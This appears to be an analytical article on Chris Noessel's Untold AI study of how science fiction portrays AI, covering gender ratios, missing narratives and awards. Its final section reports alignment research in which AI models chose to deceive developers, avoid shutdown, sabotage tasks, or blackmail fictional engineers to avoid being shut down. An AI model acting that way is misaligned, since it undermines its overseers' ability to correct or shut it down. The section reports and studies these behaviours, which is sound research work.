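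Noessel checked whether the supply of voice actors or the makeup of the audience could explain the 5:1 ratio of male to female. On a large casting site he found 42,786 male and 24,347 female non-union voice actors, which is under 2:1, and the union actors were closer to even. Science-fiction audiences are about 60% male, not the 83% that would match a 5:1 ratio (he printed 73%, apparently by mistake). He concluded that writers treat male as the default.

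Noessel also tagged whether each character's gender mattered to the plot, as it does for Samantha in *Her*, whose user is a man attracted to women. In most cases it didn't. Female characters were overrepresented among those whose gender mattered, and male and ungendered characters among the rest. In a guest post for the series, Pearl attributed the pattern to a habit of making characters male unless something about the role seems to call for a woman. She noted that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are the real-world exception, since most have a female voice, while robots with bodies are more often gendered male.

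A 2:1 male majority is not unique to AI characters, however. Noessel cites an analysis of 1,000 film scripts in which men had at least twice as many characters as women and at least twice as much dialogue. *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films* (2026) describes the overrepresentation of men and male non-human characters as persistent across nearly every medium, including children's books. Science fiction may be worse than most genres. *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (2026) reports that only 29 of the 211 major science-fiction films released between 2009 and 2018 (14%) had a female solo lead. The overall ratio for screen AIs therefore mostly reflects the gender imbalance in film, but that imbalance does not explain the 5:1 ratio as easily.

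### Bodies, servants and masters

To see whether gender went with other traits, Noessel compared the number of characters that had each combination with the number chance would predict. If *N* is the number of characters, *p* and *q* are the shares with each trait and *O* is the number with both, his measure is

$$d = \frac{O - Npq}{N}$$

For example, 7% of the characters are very good and 10% are biologically female, so about 2.3 characters would be both by chance, and he found two. Since *d* is a share of the whole survey, one percentage point equals about three characters, and many of his results depend on only a few.

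AIs that look exactly like people are more often female, robots with a human shape but visible machinery are more often male, and mechanical-looking robots tend to be neither. In *Gendered AI*, Noessel guesses that human-looking AIs are common because a line of dialogue costs less than a robot suit and because audiences read emotions more easily from a face. Neither reason explains why these AIs are so often women. A more likely explanation is the hypersexualisation of AI in cinema. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter*, a Royal Society announcement from December 2018, presents a review that criticised this and gave *Ex Machina* as an example.

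Pearl's observation about disembodied AI did not hold up, at least on Noessel's definitions. *Gendered AI* lists eight disembodied AIs with female voices, including Samantha, and only one with a male voice, JARVIS from the Marvel films. But this category excludes HAL, which Noessel classed as "architectural", and the talking car in *Knight Rider*, which he classed as "vehicular". Grouping together all AIs without a humanlike or robot body could give quite a different ratio.

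Noessel was most surprised by the results on subservience. *Gendered AI* puts free-willed male characters at 3.5% above chance, or about 11 characters, and free-willed female characters at 0.61% above, or two. Free-willed characters with another gender or none are 4.1% below chance. Female characters are slightly underrepresented among the slavishly obedient. Noessel concluded that the data showed no bias towards female servants, and suspected that the ones people remember stand out because of how society treats real women.

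I would be wrong to read this as clearing the films of the original charge, so the measure needs a closer look.

Noessel tagged whether a character had to obey someone, not whether it was deferential or sexualised, and he admitted that this was cruder than he wanted. He based the tags on each character's state at the end of the story, so an AI that serves for most of a film and then breaks free can count as free-willed. The hosts of *Westworld* count as free-willed even though their operators can shut them down with a command.

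The gender imbalance is far greater among the masters. *Gendered AI* reports twelve male masters for every female one, among those with a gender. Only five are female, and two of those are Skynet, shown with the same woman's face. Noessel found that female AIs are more likely than chance to have a male master, which fits Baxter's complaint better than the subservience figures do. He also wrote that male AIs have "anything but" a female master, but two of his five female masters do have male AIs. Barbarella commands the male-voiced Alphy, and Martha owns the copy of her dead partner in "Be Right Back". Five cases are too few for any pattern among the female masters to mean much.

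In *Gendered AI*, male characters tend to be very good or very evil, while female characters stay closer to neutral. Noessel called the goodness scale "highly debatable". Only three characters choose a gender for reasons other than deception, and all three choose female. One is Lal, the child of the android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*.

### Who builds the AI on screen

*Who Makes AI?* (2023), by Cave, Dihal and colleagues at Cambridge, later addressed a related question with a more systematic sample. Of 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, 142 had AI in them, and 86 of those showed or mentioned the AI's makers. Only nine of the 116 makers (8%) were female, including an alien and a company run by an emoji, whereas women hold 22% of real AI jobs. The male total includes nine companies led by men, but excluding companies from both totals barely changes the female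 share.

That is about twelve male makers for every female one, the same as Noessel's ratio for masters. The two groups overlap only partly, since an AI's maker and its master can be different people. But the Cambridge films were chosen by a fixed rule based on revenue and prizes, so Noessel's choice of shows is unlikely to fully explain his result.

Cave and colleagues also looked at how films portray the makers of AI. Of the 38 makers portrayed as geniuses, 37 were male. In five of the nine films with a female maker, she is a man's employee, wife or daughter. The earliest female maker is Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers* (1997), a comedy of the kind Noessel left out. The team worries that such portrayals discourage women from working in AI, and cites surveys in which women say role models and perceptions influenced their careers. The study counted characters and did not measure whether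 the portrayals have that effect.

### How people treat a gendered AI

Gender labels seem to change how people behave towards AI. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. The researchers labelled each partner as a human or a bot, and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. Participants exploited female-labelled bots more than female-labelled humans, and distrusted male-labelled bots more than male-labelled humans.

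The journal *iScience* published the experiment in December 2025. In a summary, Bazazi and colleagues add that people typically perceive ChatGPT as male unless someone emphasises abilities they consider feminine, such as emotional support. Noessel found a similar male default on screen, although users could have learned this assumption almost anywhere.

People respond to a bot's behaviour as well as its label. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants knew whether each partner was a machine and exchanged messages with it before deciding whether to cooperate. They cooperated with fair-minded AI agents about as often as with people, but less with agents that were selfish or that cooperated unconditionally. The study varied the agents' behaviour but not their gender, so it is unclear whether fair behaviour would also protect a female-labelled bot from exploitation.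 To link any of these findings to films, researchers would have to vary what people watch before they play.

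## What Noessel found fiction leaves out, and what he asked of storytellers

In June 2018, Noessel answered his original question on Sci-fi interfaces with a list of untold imperatives, the recommendations he could match to no takeaway. He sorted all the imperatives, seen and untold, into five groups:

| Group | Seen | Untold | Examples of untold imperatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the right AI | 11 | 7 | Security, stated confidence, explanations, human review |
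| Build the AI right | 2 | 7 | Research funding, design tools, more kinds of expert |
| Manage the risks | 9 | 6 | Risk evaluation, labour markets, liability law |
| Monitor AIs | 1 | 1 | Metrics for AI's effects and capabilities |
| Encourage an accurate cultural narrative | 0 | 4 | AI literacy, avoiding hype |
| Total | 23 | 25 | |

These totals come from counting the imperatives in Noessel's lists. He listed "create effective public policy" as both seen and untold, but it is counted here only once, as seen. Noessel reported 22 seen and 27 untold, which makes 49, one more than the number of separate imperatives. Counting public policy twice also makes 49, but with 23 seen and 26 untold, so he probably counted it twice and counted one other imperative as untold rather than seen.

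The July poster has 29 untold imperatives. Noessel had added two manifestos by then, but the one new imperative he named, on models of governance, matched a fair number of films, so it can't explain the increase. Slightly more than half of the imperatives on the June list are untold, whichever way they are counted.

### The gaps in each group

"Build the right AI" covers the finished system. Noessel found shows relevant to human welfare, bias, goal alignment and the ability to switch an AI off. He found none in which an AI explains its reasoning, someone appeals an AI's decision to a human, or an AI states how confident it is in its advice. His example of such advice is a recommendation to go back to school for a doctorate, given with only 16% certainty.

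Noessel explains that films have plenty of good AIs but rarely show why they are good. BB-8, the round droid in the later *Star Wars* films, is simply made that way. The closest he came to offering a cause was a joke that droids might learn from rewards, since Amidala formally thanks R2-D2 in *The Phantom Menace*. AI villains likewise tend to be bad for no reason or for a human one, such as revenge.

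Some of these gaps are doubtful. Noessel listed security as untold, yet he later gave an award to *Psycho-Pass: The Movie*, in which a corrupt government benefits from a hacked crime-suppression AI. He listed reliability because all screen AIs are "reliable", but HAL reports a fault in a working part.

"Build the AI right" is about process, where the gap is much wider. Development is slow and repetitive, and the product often looks wrong until just before the end, so films reduce it to a montage. *Person of Interest*, a television series about a surveillance AI, came closest, showing the AI's construction in flashbacks when they mattered to the plot. Noessel suggested showing the bad AI that results from bad practice, or using a long series with the right frame story. His explanation for the gap works for design tools. It works less well for research cooperation or the choice of experts,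 because films have made good drama out of people building bombs and rockets.

On risk management, Noessel found shows about mind crimes, autonomous weapons, privacy and the control of powerful AI by a single group. He found none about methods for evaluating risk, ways to manage upheaval in the labour market, a fair distribution of benefits, or several areas of law. He reasoned that any film with a dangerous AI shows people failing to manage a risk, but that such films seldom show how the AI became dangerous. Real risk management also tries to prevent the disaster that a thriller needs. That could explain the lack of stories about risk evaluation, but not the lack of stories about lay-offs or lawsuits, which supply plenty of conflict without any disaster.

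On monitoring, Noessel first wrote "I have no idea", and pointed out that police and courtroom dramas offer proven formulas. Later in the same post, he suggested that a writer would have to explain the AI and then its monitor without letting exposition obscure the plot. He expected stories about monitoring only once the screen conventions for AI had settled. But the monitoring group has just two imperatives, one seen in fiction and one untold, so there may be little pattern to explain.

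No show matched anything in the last group, which includes teaching legislators about AI and avoiding another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest after too much hype. Noessel explained that these imperatives concern how to tell stories rather than what to tell them about. If so, his method could hardly have found a match, except for the call for researchers to work with legislators, which a political drama could easily show.

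### Audiences and producers

Noessel thought fiction told many stories about the right AI and about risk, but left out the important details. He blamed poor AI literacy. To viewers who know little about AI, a computer that gains feelings from spilled champagne may seem as plausible as one that tricks people into letting it escape. Producers choose scripts they expect to work with those viewers. Even a producer who knows better has little reason to object, because the job is to make a film. The film then helps shape the next audience's ideas about AI.

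Noessel called this a chicken-and-egg problem and thought the main solution was a more knowledgeable audience. If people learn much of what they know about AI from films, it is unclear where that knowledge would come from, though Noessel did mention direct experience as another source. Vicsek and Pinter's later group of students, who had used chatbots, drew less on films than the earlier group, so experience may weaken the cycle even if films don't change.

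### The writing prompts

To encourage different stories, Noessel wrote 18 story ideas and one idea for a board game. He attached them to the five groups, but some clearly dramatise a particular imperative:

- A jurist in a department called Human Recourse takes over cases from an AI judge. She learns that a court secretly convicted the original AI judge of a mind crime against her. The setting depends on accountability, the right to have a human review an AI's decision.
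- A detective who distrusts technology investigates misbehaving AIs, then gets the best-paid job of his career from a client that is itself a general AI. The story needs some way to tell when an AI is going wrong, which is the purpose of the missing metrics.
- A politician campaigns against all AI in the style of the Red Scare and destroys public funding for it. Secret corporate and military projects flourish, and their AI eventually takes over. Here the cause of the disaster is a public that knows too little about AI.

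These prompts work because their plots would collapse without the imperative. Others are weaker by Noessel's own standards. In one, an AI Sherlock Holmes creates an AI Moriarty for job security, the kind of human motive Noessel criticised in screen villains. None of the prompts centres on liability, unemployment or how confident an AI says it is. Leaving out the last seems a missed chance, since an AI that is wrong but sounds certain would be easy to film.

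### The awards

Noessel also wanted to reward shows that already did well. He announced a top ten in the form of a comic awards ceremony, the Fritzes, named after Fritz Lang. A show gained one point for each takeaway that matched an imperative and lost five for each "pointless and distracting myth". Noessel then multiplied the result by the show's Rotten Tomatoes rating, to favour stories that were also well told. If *m* is the number of matched takeaways, *k* the number of myths and *T* the rating as a fraction, the score is

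$$S = (m - 5k) \times T$$

A hypothetical film with six matched takeaways, no myths and a rating of 80% would score 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. Adding one myth would lower its score to (6 − 5) × 0.8 = 0.8.

When a score is negative, the formula wrongly rewards a lower critics' rating. With three matches and one myth, *Night Ward* would score −1.6, but the same show with a rating of 20% would score −0.4 and rank higher. This couldn't affect a top ten of shows with positive scores, but it would distort the bottom of a full ranking.

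*Person of Interest* won by a wide margin. Its heroes use a back door into a tightly constrained anti-terrorism AI to save people from crimes, while a rival AI without such constraints seeks control. Noessel credited the series with covering goal fixity, economic coercion, mind crimes and "perverse instantiation", in which an AI fulfils the wording of a goal in a way nobody wanted. It also covered instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with different final goals will seek some of the same means, such as resources. The series had high ratings and, by his reckoning, no myths.

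Noessel argued that the series had many chances to make a mistake over its five seasons, but it also had more chances to collect points, and the formula doesn't adjust for length. His praise for its treatment of "ubiquitous superintelligence" is also odd, because he had earlier doubted that film or television had ever shown a proper super AI.

*Alien* came second and *Colossus: The Forbin Project* third. *The Terminator* came eighth (numbered 007, because the list starts at 000), although elsewhere in the series Noessel blamed the franchise for keeping the idea of inherently evil AI alive. He credited the film with showing why people need to be able to shut an AI down and why its goals should include human welfare. Critics almost unanimously praise the film, so it would have kept nearly all its points.

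Noessel probably didn't apply a five-point penalty for evil AI, because it would have been hard to overcome. He doesn't say which myths the penalty covered, but the Future of Life Institute, whose list he had used to dismiss takeaways, counts AI turning evil as a myth. He may have had the sequels in mind when he complained about evil, since in the original film Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat to its existence. The score leaves out much of what he disliked about the franchise.

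### Reception

Untold AI seems to have reached designers more than researchers. Sebastian Luehr worked with Noessel to turn the analysis into a visualisation, *Stories about A.I. in 100+ years of sci-fi movies*, which appears in the Information is Beautiful Awards showcase. Noessel recorded his 2020 talk for the Media, Arts and Design conference. Direct academic citations are hard to find, and even *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which covers almost the same question, does not cite him. The similarities between his conclusions and later research are therefore not evidence that he influenced it.

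### What other experts thought was missing

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling interviewed 25 academics online in the summer of 2020. The participants worked in fields from computing and engineering to literature and education, and 16 did not identify as male. Chubb and colleagues asked which stories about AI were common, how these differed from reality, who told them and which were missing. They coded the answers by theme.

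The participants thought that common stories about AI portrayed it either as a threat or as the solution to everything. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. Over half brought up AI in art and creative work as a subject missing from these stories. Others wanted stories about health, the environment, social justice, or AI's unglamorous work in farms, factories and postal sorting. One predicted that "a lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories."

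One of the suggested subjects, AI that helps to find tumours in X-rays, was an everyday use that Noessel had also wanted to see in fiction. Both studies also found a shortage of stories about sharing AI's benefits fairly. But most of his untold imperatives concern how people should build and govern AI, while the academics mainly wanted to hear about its uses. Some academics also counted job losses among the common stories, whereas Noessel listed labour markets as untold. Both could be right, because the academics were thinking of news and corporate publicity as well as films.

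Noessel put the blame mainly on what audiences and producers don't know, while Chubb and colleagues put it mainly on who has the power to tell stories, especially technology companies and a narrow group of mostly white, male writers and executives. They considered two possible futures, one in which sensational stories fade as AI becomes ordinary, as they did with earlier technologies, and one in which stories from people with little power never get a hearing. More AI literacy would do little to prevent the second.

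The interviews are a limited guide to what fiction leaves out. Chubb and colleagues studied what academics believed about stories and did not survey the stories themselves. They also asked participants to imagine AI in academic life, games, culture and storytelling, which probably encouraged the answers about creativity and education. Almost all the participants considered superintelligence a subject for fiction. One dismissed the idea that AI could substitute for humans as "absolute nonsense", a judgement that now looks wrong.

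### When AI models are the audience

Neither Noessel nor the academics considered that AI models might learn from stories about AI. Developers train language models on text that includes novels, film summaries and arguments about what AI will do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They trained small models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from scratch, and varied only the material about AI.

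The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios had matching documents in the added training text and others had none. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
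| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect even though the added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Bad examples had a small effect, which did not extend to the scenarios without matching documents. Much of the benefit of the good examples survived further training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which the researchers could not fully explain.

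This experiment does not isolate the effect of science fiction, because the filter removed most other discussion of AI, including research on its dangers, along with fictional villains such as HAL. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of Noessel's nine manifestos, describes many AIs that behave disastrously. A model trained on such texts could learn bad behavior from an expert's warning as easily as from a film, whether the film portrays goal fixity accurately or is silly.

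Tice and colleagues also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped little, and far less than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suspected that too much of the text was plot and scenery, and acknowledged that the dilemma documents closely resembled the test.

Anthropic had more success with stories. In earlier tests, AI models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Anthropic's Claude had fallen back on expectations about AI that it "most likely" learned from science fiction. In a related sabotage test, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which fits that explanation. But the team did not remove science fiction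 from the training data to see what changed. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), presents the explanation as much more certain than the research does.

The team generated new stories in which AIs behave well and the narration gives the characters' reasons as well as their actions. Training on these stories, together with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of an AI refusing to do wrong, which reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included better ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

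That is close to Noessel's complaint about BB-8. He wanted stories to explain why an AI is good so that people would understand it. For a model, the explanation seems to matter more than the good behaviour alone. But the team was unsure which features of the stories were necessary, and thought any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, used fiction to test AI instead of to train it. They had a language model recall decisions by AIs and robots in 824 works, including 95 scientific books, and turn them into 9,056 questions with alternative answers. Where three human raters agreed about an answer, the fictional AIs' decisions matched human judgement 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched it 79.4% of the time, and up to 95.8% with a written constitution. One of the constitutions that reached the top score was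 an amended version of the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction.

The comparison makes the model look better than it should. The human-rated part of the test has only 51 questions from six works, including *The Terminator* and *2001*, so the 21.2% is hardly typical of fictional AI. The model also had an easier task, since it only had to classify answers as acceptable or not, while the fictional AIs were judged on what they did.

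Sermanet and colleagues also had a language model label the reasons for bad decisions across 783 works. The most common were misinterpreted instructions (14.8%), utilitarian calculation (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). This seems to contradict Noessel, who ranked surprising interpretations of instructions only 26th and thought that fiction seldom explained why an AI was bad. Novels may explain more than films do, but some of the labelled reasons may also not come from the stories, because a language model will usually produce a reason when prompted for one, even if the writer gave none.

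The researchers took Gemini's good results as a sign that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to disastrously misunderstand its instructions. But an AI can understand what people want and still not do it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and chose it anyway.
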